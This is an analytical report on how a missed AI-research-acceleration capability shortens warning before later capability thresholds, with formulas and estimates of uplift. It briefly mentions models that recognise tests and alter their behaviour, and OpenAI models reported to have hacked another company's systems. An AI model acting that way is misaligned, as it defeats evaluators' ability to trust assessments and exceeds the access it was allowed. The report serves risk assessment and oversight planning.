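# How a missed AI research automation capability shortens the warning before later capability thresholds

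## What the argument claims and what it assumes

The companies that build the most capable AI systems test new models for abilities that could do serious harm, and several have published policies that call for stronger safeguards after certain findings. One ability they test for is skill at AI research. A model with that skill helps build its successors, so those successors acquire the other abilities the developer worries about sooner. If the tests miss the skill, progress can speed up while the people in charge of safeguards still plan for the old pace, leaving them with less warning than they expect.

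Suppose a developer runs a full set of tests on a new model in January and concludes that the model cannot noticeably speed up AI research. Based on the past trend, it also expects that in about ten months its models will be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The next full tests are due in July, four months before then. But the conclusion about research is wrong. The developer's own researchers have no reason to avoid the model, so they use it in their daily work, and the pace of progress doubles. If the pace doubles at once and stays doubled, ten months of progress take five, and the developer has a model with the dangerous ability in June, a month before the next tests. The January finding on biology was correct when the testers made it, but it went out of date twice as fast as they had reason to expect.

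### The terms

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out four in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. They cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage, and automated research in key fields, including AI.

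An assessment interval is the longest time, or the largest gain in capability, that a developer allows between full assessments. Anthropic's 2024 policy used both measures. It required a full assessment after six months or after a fourfold rise in effective compute, according to Zach Stein-Perlman's forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024).

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a developer trains with three times as much compute as a year ago and needs only a third as much to reach the same capability, its effective compute has risen ninefold. Anthropic uses these numbers to explain that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one, an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase. Developers can't measure effective compute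 directly, so they infer it from test scores, and Stein-Perlman points out that this inference is noisy.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) chose this index to measure the pace of progress because its benchmarks vary widely in difficulty, which puts old and new models on one scale, and because it stays informative as long as some of those benchmarks remain unsolved.

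Two more quantities are easy to confuse. Research uplift is the increase in AI researchers' output that comes from using AI systems. The speed multiplier is the new rate of overall capability progress divided by the old rate. Anthropic cautions that "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress", and its ninefold example shows one reason. If AI doubles the pace of efficiency gains while compute grows as before, a year brings a 3 × 9 = 27-fold rise, which is what a year and a half used to bring. The speed multiplier is then 1.5. (That sum is an extension of Anthropic's example and does not appear in the policy.)

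### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The model can speed up AI research.
2. The assessment misses this.
3. The developer uses the model in its research regardless.
4. Overall AI progress quickens as a result.
5. The assessment schedule still reflects the old pace.

If all five premises hold, the next capability threshold arrives sooner than planned, and the people responsible for safeguards learn of the change late or not at all. Each premise can fail, and the consequences depend on which one does.

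If the model cannot speed up research at all, the testers were right and the schedule stands. This is hard to argue for the newest models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. The same systems still fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do, so even where they clearly help, it is uncertain how much.

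If the assessment instead catches the ability, progress still speeds up, but the developer expects it and can test more often or hold the model back. An assessment can miss the ability in several ways. Testers may not draw out everything a model can do. In a passage quoted by Stein-Perlman, Anthropic wrote that it expected it had "substantially under-elicited" an earlier model's capabilities. A member of Anthropic's staff replied to his post that the model was far enough below the thresholds for this not to matter, which is a fair answer for a model with a wide margin. Testers may also measure the wrong thing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, observe that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as generating and choosing ideas. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI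 Companies*, point to models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. There may also be fewer outside checks for this ability. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, complains that outside bodies test OpenAI's models for biological and cyber risk but none tests them for self-improvement.

The argument assumes that the developer uses the model in its own research, since otherwise the missed capability would not speed up progress. This is the least doubtful premise. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that OpenAI says practically every part of the company uses AI assistance. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's newly merged code in November 2026, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. If anything, a mistaken assessment makes such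 use more likely, because the safeguards tied to the threshold never take effect.

The step from busy researchers to faster overall progress is much less secure. Chan, Winter and colleagues list four sources of friction:

- Each further advance may take more effort than the last.
- Experiments need compute, and training needs data.
- Some research tasks may resist automation.
- Some processes take a fixed stretch of time, such as training runs that can last three months or more.

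Even if research uplift is real, friction could absorb the whole gain, leaving the speed multiplier at one and the old schedule correct. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found only limited evidence on whether today's partial automation speeds up general capabilities. The premise requires only a single lasting rise in the pace of progress, not self-sustaining acceleration.

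Finally, the assessment schedule might adjust to faster progress. If assessments are scheduled by capability gained instead of by months, the next one comes sooner when progress quickens, provided that somebody measures the gain correctly and in time. Extra assessments between the regular ones can also help, depending on what triggers them. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research. For an internal model, the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, so a missed capability does not start them.

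### How this differs from a missed biological or cyber capability

A developer can overlook a biological or cyber capability in much the same way, and the immediate harm may be far worse. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each path of misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a successful attempt. If testers miss a biological capability, at least one of those estimates is too low for a model already in use, and people are in more danger than the developer believes until somebody corrects the mistake. But the missed capability does not help build a better model, so it does not bring the next threshold closer.

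For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues track the rate of progress instead of the product, because no single path leads from this capability to harm. Missing the capability harms nobody directly, but it shortens the useful life of every other finding, including the correct ones. The hypothetical developer's verdict on biology was sound in January but worthless by June, even though the biological tests contained no error. Fist and colleagues describe the general effect as the early arrival of risks that would otherwise come later, "perhaps much later". According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a burst of such progress would leave less time to address every other AI risk, from job losses to misaligned systems.

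How much a lost month of warning matters depends on the kind of defence needed. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that in computer security, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI systems, so protection might keep up. Defence is harder in biology because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. An unnoticed speed-up in AI research therefore probably does the most harm in fields where preparation depends on factories, clinics and legislation.

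Finding flaws in software and writing research code have different effects once a model can do them. But they draw on overlapping skills, so testers who underrate a model at one have probably underrated it at the other.

### Where the parts come from

No one seems to have published the whole argument. The chain of premises above combines claims that different authors made for their own purposes.

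Anthropic's policy links AI research to the other thresholds. One reason it gives for monitoring AI's ability to do AI research is that this ability alone could speed up capability gains until "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". The policy treats this as a danger of the ability but does not address how its own reporting dates would be affected if an assessment missed the ability.

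Stein-Perlman wrote in 2024 that a six-month interval between tests "seems fine for now". But he thought that once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, people should be uncomfortable with a developer whose assurance was that it had tested within the last six months and found itself outside the safety buffer. This buffer is the margin kept between a model's measured ability and the danger level. He would then want tests on the final model before release, though he granted that these delay releases and tempt developers to rush the testing. His reasoning extends to the present case, since a margin that covers six months of ordinary progress covers three months at double the pace. He does not discuss a developer that is unaware that progress has sped up.

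Chan, Padarath and colleagues ask whether oversight can keep pace as AI research accelerates. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap, they argue, because AI researchers produce more work per day to check and human institutions may not speed up when AI does. It could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave extensive logs and can help with the checking.

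Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which Forethought labels as rough, comes closest to stating the full argument. It sets the danger level at AI that triples a developer's pace of software progress, so that the compute needed for a given result halves every four months instead of every twelve. It calls for a test cautious enough that a model capable of causing the tripling would be very unlikely to fail it. A doubling of the pace is meant to serve as the early warning, but Forethought warns that sudden acceleration would leave little time between the doubling and the tripling, and that developers may have to test more often when progress is faster. The note therefore covers both missed capabilities and outdated testing schedules, but it treats them separately and does not estimate how much warning is lost when they occur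 together.

### Could a developer overlook this?

The obvious objection is that a company would be unlikely to miss a large speed-up in its own work. Clymer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that growing automation is "unlikely to catch developers off guard", because developers can track how much code AI agents write, how long a task the agents can take over, and how useful technical staff find them. Forethought likewise expects AI's part in any acceleration to be "pretty obvious to people in the lab". Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has announced it may soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI, which lends the objection some support.

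The objection is strong against the claim that a company would have no idea what was happening in its own offices. It is weaker when the speed-up is modest, and it doesn't address the difference between what staff notice and what an assessment records. For example, Anterola and colleagues used Anthropic's own variant of the ECI, with values read off a chart, and found a gain of 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. That is about 44 points a year, roughly 2.7 times the rate of about 16 a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, according to Fist and colleagues. The two indices use different selections of benchmarks, and both results may be accurate. Still, someone who scheduled assessments using Epoch's figures would have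 had no reason to change the schedule.

A visible jump in progress also does not show what caused it. Anterola and colleagues allow that a break in the compute trend, if there was one, could explain faster progress, and the gain they measured came before Mythos was available to help with research. Staff may be convinced that AI caused the change while the official assessment treats it as a good year and leaves the forecast date for the next threshold unchanged. Forethought is confident that people in the lab will see the change, but it also asks for controlled trials and staff surveys, partly so that outsiders can check the judgement.

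## Calculating the lost lead time for a constant uplift

The developer in the January example expected to have ten months before its models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but it had five. In general, the lead time lost to a missed speed-up depends on how far off the next threshold seemed, how much faster progress became, and how long nobody noticed. The formulas for this loss, and all the numbers calculated from them below, are this report's own.

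At month 0, progress speeds up by a constant factor m, the speed multiplier. The planned time, T, is how long it would take to reach the next threshold at the old rate. The detection delay, d, is the time from month 0 until the people responsible for safeguards recognise the faster progress.

One easy mistake when choosing the inputs is to use research uplift in place of m. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Dividing a planned 24 months by 12 puts the threshold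 two months away, whereas dividing by 1.9 puts it almost 13 months away.

The other mistake is to take T and m from different baselines. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's policy as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose a planner worked out T from last year's trend, when progress was already 1.5 times that earlier rate. Then the doubled pace is only 1.33 times the planner's "old rate", and a threshold planned for month 24 is reached in month 18 rather than month 12.

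### The three formulas

It helps to measure distance in months of progress at the old rate. At month 0 the next threshold is T such months away. The developer now covers m of them in every calendar month, so it reaches the threshold after T/m months. If the faster pace continues, the threshold arrives earlier than planned by

T − T/m = T(1 − 1/m).

The people responsible for safeguards find out at month d. Their remaining warning is

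T/m − d.

They had been counting on T − d. The shortfall is T(1 − 1/m) again, however long the delay was.

Now suppose that they can do something about it, and that progress returns to the old rate as soon as they find out. By then the developer has covered md months' worth of old-rate progress in d months. Everything after detection takes as long as originally planned, so the threshold arrives early by the surplus alone, and the lost lead time is

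(m − 1)d.

This holds for d up to T/m. After that, the developer has crossed the threshold, and slowing down can't undo that. The lost lead time reaches its maximum, T(1 − 1/m), at d = T/m.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* also divides a stretch of progress by a multiplier to estimate dates for a series of AI milestones. It lists the years each step would take without a speedup, alongside an "AI R&D progress multiplier". The step from an AI vastly better than the best human researchers to one much better than the best human at every cognitive task is listed at 95 years, with a multiplier of 250. Dividing gives about four and a half months, close to the five months between the forecast dates. However, the 80 per cent interval around the 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million, so the result is no more reliable than the estimate of T.

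### A worked example

If a developer expects to reach a threshold in 24 months and a speed-up goes unrecognised for the first six, the people responsible for safeguards believe they have 18 months left when they find out.

| Speed multiplier (m) | Threshold arrives at month | Earlier than planned by | Remaining warning at month 6 | Lost lead time if detection restores the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
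| 1.25 | 19.2 | 4.8 months | 13.2 months | 1.5 months |
| 1.5 | 16 | 8 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 12 | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 8 | 16 months | 2 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 6 | 18 months | 0 months | 18 months |

At a multiplier of two, the level at which Anthropic draws its own line, the developer reaches the threshold at month 12. If it returns to the old pace at month 6, it gets there at month 18 instead, which is still six months early. (The remaining warning is also six months in that row, but only because the delay happens to be a quarter of the planned time.)

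Forecasters in a pilot study were asked how likely it was that six years of AI progress would soon fit into two, which is a multiplier of three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives their median probabilities as 20 per cent for AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent for skilled generalists. With a multiplier of four, the developer would cross the threshold in the same month that anyone first notices the faster pace. With a multiplier of five, it would cross at 4.8 months, more than a month before anyone notices.

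### How the losses grow

Lost lead time is proportional to both the delay and the excess speed, m − 1, so doubling both quadruples the loss. A multiplier of 1.5 that goes unrecognised for three months shortens the warning by 1.5 months, while a multiplier of 2 that goes unrecognised for six months shortens it by six. Progress in the second case is only a third faster, but the excess over the old pace is twice as large. An assessor who estimates a multiplier of 1.25 when the true value is 1.5 therefore underestimates the lost lead time by half.

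By contrast, the reduction in time to the threshold levels off at T as m grows. A multiplier of two removes half the planned time, four removes three quarters, and ten removes nine tenths. Most of the change therefore comes from the first doubling. In the table, the threshold arrives 12 months earlier with a multiplier of two than with a multiplier of one, but only two months earlier with four than with three.

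The difference between three and four matters because those two months are all the warning that was left.

### What detection buys

If the developer can return to the old pace after detection, the remaining warning grows from T/m − d to T − md, which is m times as long. At a multiplier of three, two months of warning become six. Each month of earlier detection also delays the threshold by m − 1 months.

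If nobody can slow the pace, the threshold arrives at T/m and the developer loses the full T(1 − 1/m) of lead time, no matter when anyone detects the uplift. Each month of delay in detection leaves one month less to prepare. If T is 24 months and m is 2, the threshold arrives at month 12, so someone who finds out at month 2 has ten months to prepare and someone who finds out at month 6 has six. Detection is still useful, but much less so than when someone can slow the pace.

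Which case applies depends partly on the source of the speed-up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's speed-up comes from using its own AI in research. If that estimate is right, a developer could remove most of the excess speed by no longer using its AI in research, but it would lose a great deal of productivity.

If researchers lost their AI assistance, progress might fall below its pace before the uplift. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so each further one takes more work. The researchers would face those harder problems with roughly the old amount of labour, and (m − 1)d would then overestimate the lost lead time.

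Competition discourages slowing down, but the delay in this example is fairly short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) builds a scenario from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with three frontier companies and a lead over a rival that allows about a year of delay. The paper presents these numbers as implications of the group's judgments, not as estimates. In the table, returning to the old pace postpones the threshold by at most six months compared with continuing at full speed, which would fit within that year. A developer with a lead of only a few weeks would have a much harder choice.

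Wanting a slower pace also doesn't guarantee one. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Unless a developer has a working way to slow down, it is safer to plan for the faster pace to continue.

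### The longest tolerable delay

Warning is useful only if it lasts long enough to prepare. Let P be the time needed to get safeguards ready once the people responsible know that they must hurry. If the faster pace continues, they finish in time only when T/m − d is at least P, so the longest tolerable delay is

T/m − P.

With T = 24 months and P = 6 months, a developer at the old pace could wait 18 months before starting its preparations and still finish by the threshold. The longest wait that leaves enough time falls to ten months at a multiplier of 1.5, six at two, and two at three. At four it is zero, because the threshold is only six months away when the speed-up begins. If m is greater than T/P, even instant detection comes too late, and the developer has to slow down or have started preparing before the speed-up.

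A considerably longer delay is tolerable if research can be slowed to its old pace upon detection. T − md must then be at least P, so the longest tolerable delay is (T − P)/m. That is nine months at a multiplier of two, six at three, and four and a half at four.

The Indian Express quotes a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around METR's estimate of m for Anthropic. With the same T and P, and no slowdown, the longest tolerable delay is ten months if m is 1.5 and about two and a half months if m is 2.8. A planner who wants the safeguards to be ready across the whole interval has to use 2.8.

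These calculations treat P as fixed. That seems right for safeguards that depend on human institutions, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes may not speed up when AI does. It is too pessimistic for other safeguards. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything inside its own AI development by the time the pace of that development doubles. AI could presumably help write the software for both. If AI shortened all preparation by the same factor m, the longest tolerable delay would again be (T − P)/m, even without a slowdown. But the slowest necessary safeguard determines how long a delay is tolerable.

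Slowing down can also lengthen the time needed to prepare safeguards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which a developer that pauses and gives all its compute to customers keeps learning at half its usual speed. If preparing the safeguards depended on that learning, six months of preparation would take twelve, and the developer would use up its entire one-year lead.

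A developer can recognise a speed-up late without harm if enough time remains. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July 2026 models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because a delay uses up the margin between T/m and P, and the developer runs short of time only once that margin is gone.

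### What the formulas assume

The formulas place the old pace, the new pace and the next threshold on one capability scale, such as the index that Anterola and colleagues use. But a planner who needs a date for biological weapons needs to know the pace of biological skill, which may not move with the index. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that automation will speed up some aspects of AI progress more than others. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns "well specified tasks", according to NDTV. If the index rises twice as fast as before but biological skill improves only 1.25 times as fast, a biological threshold expected at month 24 arrives at month 19.2, not month 12. If biological skill improves three times as fast, the threshold arrives at month 8. An overall multiplier can therefore give a date that is too early or too late, so a planner should use a multiplier for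 the specific ability where the data allow it.

The formulas also assume that the pace jumps at month 0. If it instead climbs steadily from the old rate to m times that rate over the detection delay, then returns to the old rate, the lost lead time is half as large, or (m − 1)d/2. With m = 2 and d = 6 months, the loss is three months instead of six. But a gradual rise is probably harder to notice, which could lengthen the delay. If the climb took twelve months and went unrecognised throughout, the loss would again be six months. Anthropic's record has elements of both patterns. 80,000 Hours describes a line of test scores that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025, while METR found, according to The Indian Express, that AI's contribution to the acceleration grew over time.

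The assumption that m stays constant afterwards is the most likely to fail. At a constant pace, the second half of the distance to a threshold takes as long as the first. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, research speed rises 28-fold over 18 months, and the most advanced models cover the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. Someone who noticed the missed capability at the halfway point, after 15 months, and assumed a constant pace would expect the second half to take another 15 months, when it would take only three.

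AI 2027 also forecasts a speed-up that grows during a step. It allots 19 years of progress to the step before the one described above, with a multiplier of 25 at the start and 250 at the end. At a constant multiplier of 25, the step would take about nine months, but the forecast dates are four months apart. If a speed-up fades instead, the threshold arrives later than T/m.

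## Estimating the size of the uplift

Every formula for lost lead time needs a value for m, the speed multiplier. A developer can estimate m from its models' benchmark scores, but only after enough releases to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good model. It can measure research uplift sooner by asking its staff, timing their work or counting their output. These methods have produced estimates from below one to about twelve. Because uplift is not the same quantity as m, anyone planning assessments has to judge how far to trust an uplift figure and then convert it to m.

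### What staff report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much value they produced, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times as much as without AI, depending on the wording. In one question, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, it asked how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

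AI can increase the speed of work much more than its value when people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If those four hours are a tenth of the week and the rest of the work goes no faster, the average gain in speed is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. Yet the website may add almost nothing to the research. METR therefore regards value as the better guide to AI's contribution to AI research, although respondents find it harder to think about.

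The value figures are still uncertain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and they may hold unusual views on AI. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, possibly because they knew from METR's earlier work how easily people overestimate such gains. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

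More than a third of the respondents were academics and PhD students, so the medians may not hold at a company that builds the most capable models. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, which should exclude work like the academic's website. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys count such work anyway.

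Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the biases in their answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes the fourfold figure from the model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) and calls it very likely an overestimate. The poll was much larger, though, than the earlier surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which each had fewer than 20 respondents.

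Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in October, but this doesn't show that uplift tripled in seven months, because the model had changed and the question may have changed too. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed to make such polls more reliable. It also suggests asking managers or in-house productivity researchers, who are closer to decisions about which AI tools are worth paying for.

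### What trials measure

People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. Fortune (2025) reports that in METR's 2025 trial, 16 software developers carried out 246 tasks from projects they were already working on. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task, then compared the times. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). On average, their estimates of AI's effect on their time were too favourable by 40 percentage points.

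That trial used the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how fast developers work now. It is still useful because it showed a gap between developers' perceived and measured speed. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated in March 2026 means that a task takes 75 per cent less time. If they overestimated the saving by the same 40 percentage points, the true saving would be 35 per cent, a gain of about 1.5 times. This calculation is only illustrative, since nobody has shown that the error carries over to other people and better tools.

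In February, METR (2026) published results from a follow-up trial that began in August 2025 and involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The central estimates correspond to speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, but both intervals include zero change.

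METR warns against relying on these numbers, because AI had become useful enough to undermine the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

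The trial therefore lacks many of the people and tasks that AI would help most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. The trial had only ten returning developers, so the evidence for even the apparent change from a slowdown to a speed-up is weak. The trials give planners a reason to discount what staff report, but not a reliable figure to use instead.

### What companies count

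A company can count output instead of asking people for their opinions. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had stayed level from 2021 to 2024, so something clearly changed. But lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

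Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for four years, so counting them as four years of research labour would exaggerate the uplift, just as counting the academic's website would.

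Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures how much of the company's AI research and development AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

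Anthropic built the index by reviewing internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. Outsiders could compare two developers only if both classified tasks in the same way.

Even a perfect index would not measure the uplift. Suppose that 26 per cent of the work people used to do now took them no time, and AI gave no help with the rest. Staff would then finish their old workload in 74 per cent of the time, a 1.35-fold speedup. The real gain could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because supervising it takes time. And if much of the work Claude leads is work that people weren't doing before, the share could rise quickly without freeing anyone's time. The index is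 more useful for spotting change. A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is a good reason to measure uplift again.

For OpenAI, Cunningham and colleagues cite a different kind of figure, the share of research compute devoted to internal coding agents, which the company said in July 2026 had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI would be unlikely to give agents so much more compute unless it found them worthwhile. But the share could still be small, and Cunningham and colleagues think that spending on running AI for research is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The figure also measures OpenAI's use of AI labour rather than how much more research it gets done.

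### From research uplift to the speed multiplier

None of these figures can be used directly in the lost lead time formula because, according to a footnote in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, doubling inputs does not necessarily double progress. Researchers' labour is only one input to research, and progress also comes from the developer training with more compute each year.

Decisions about training can change how fast models improve, regardless of how productive researchers are. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions an early September blog post in which OpenAI gave an update on automating research. OpenAI said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. During such a pause, researchers may be several times as productive as before while the company's models improve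 more slowly.

The conversion below, which is this report's own arithmetic, assumes that training continues as usual. It has three steps.

1. Work out how much research effort rises. Labour accounts for one third of the cost of research, and compute for the other two thirds. The two combine as a weighted geometric mean, so research effort is proportional to labour to the power of 1/3 times compute to the power of 2/3. If labour becomes four times as productive and compute stays the same, research effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.59.
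2. Work out how much algorithmic progress speeds up. If it is proportional to research effort, it also runs 1.59 times as fast.
3. Average this with the growth of training compute, which AI labour leaves unchanged. If algorithms and compute each supply half of overall progress, m is 0.5 × 1.59 + 0.5 × 1, or about 1.3.

In general, if u is the labour gain, s is labour's share of research cost and a is the share of progress that comes from algorithms,

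m = 1 + a(u^s − 1).

A twofold labour gain gives an m of about 1.13. To double overall progress while compute grows as before, algorithmic progress would have to triple, which would take a 27-fold (3³) labour gain. A company whose staff truthfully report getting ten times as much done could therefore still be short of the doubling at which Anthropic sets its threshold.

The exponent of one third is based on an argument about how developers divide their budgets between staff and compute. A developer that wants as much research as possible for its money will adjust the split until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research from either. At that point, an input's share of the cost equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when the developer adds 1 per cent more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries make up about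 a third of the cost of training models, so 1 per cent more labour should raise research effort by about a third of 1 per cent. Even if developers don't divide their budgets optimally, the shares still reflect what they believe each input is worth.

### How far the assumptions hold

The argument about spending is sound for small changes, but the effect of a gain as large as fourfold depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. A team with four times as many researchers but no additional compute for experiments might get far more research done if the extra researchers can design smaller and better experiments, but it won't if they mostly wait for the same machines.

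A weighted harmonic mean describes research in which labour is a poor substitute for compute. It gives the same result as speeding up one third of a job while the other two thirds take as long as before, so research effort can never rise by more than half. A weighted arithmetic mean describes research in which labour can completely replace compute. The weighted geometric mean lies between these two cases. The table shows the value of m in each case, with labour at one third of cost and algorithms supplying half of progress.

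| Labour gain | m if labour replaces compute poorly (harmonic) | m in the middle case (geometric) | m if labour replaces compute fully (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 4-fold | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| 12-fold | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.83 |
| 27-fold | 1.24 | 2.00 | 5.33 |

The assumption about how easily labour can replace compute in AI research hardly matters for a twofold gain, but it matters more than anything else for a twelvefold gain. The evidence doesn't settle which assumption is right. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments instead of final training runs, which shows how much research depends on compute.

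Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) describes a researcher's experience of the same limit. Given a research task that was already well optimised, the AI wasted experiments, waited on many runs and chose poorly which ideas to pursue. The author believes AI could speed up research enormously if it got more out of expensive experiments than the best human experts do, but expects this to take at least several years at the current rate of improvement. That suggests a value below the one in the arithmetic column for now.

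Anthropic's own record also makes the harmonic column hard to accept. In the harmonic case, m can never exceed 1.25, however productive the staff become. METR estimates m at 1.9. If about 80 per cent of the excess over 1 is credited to AI, m from AI alone is about 1.7. Even the low end of METR's confidence interval, 1.5, would give 1.4.

The geometric column fits better, converting the twelvefold gain that staff reported to 1.64, close to 1.7. But the match may be a coincidence. If staff overstated their gain, as people in METR's first trial did, the conversion must be too low by enough to offset the overstatement. A true fourfold gain would convert to only 1.3. METR's figure may also be too high for capabilities in general, since it covers well-specified tasks, where AI-assisted research may bring the fastest improvement.

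Labour's share of the cost could also differ from one third, and cheap AI labour could change it. The compute that runs a company's AI agents counts as labour spending, along with salaries, and not as spending on experiments. If agents took over so much research that human and AI labour together made up half of the cost, a fourfold gain would give an m of 1.5, and a ninefold gain would be enough to double progress. If labour instead became so cheap relative to experiments that its share fell to a quarter, a fourfold gain would give an m of 1.2, and doubling progress would take an 81-fold gain.

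There is no public data on what developers spend on running AI for research, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The companies have these figures, though, and an auditor could ask for them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that developers track the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, and how they divide up their compute. It describes both as relatively straightforward to measure.

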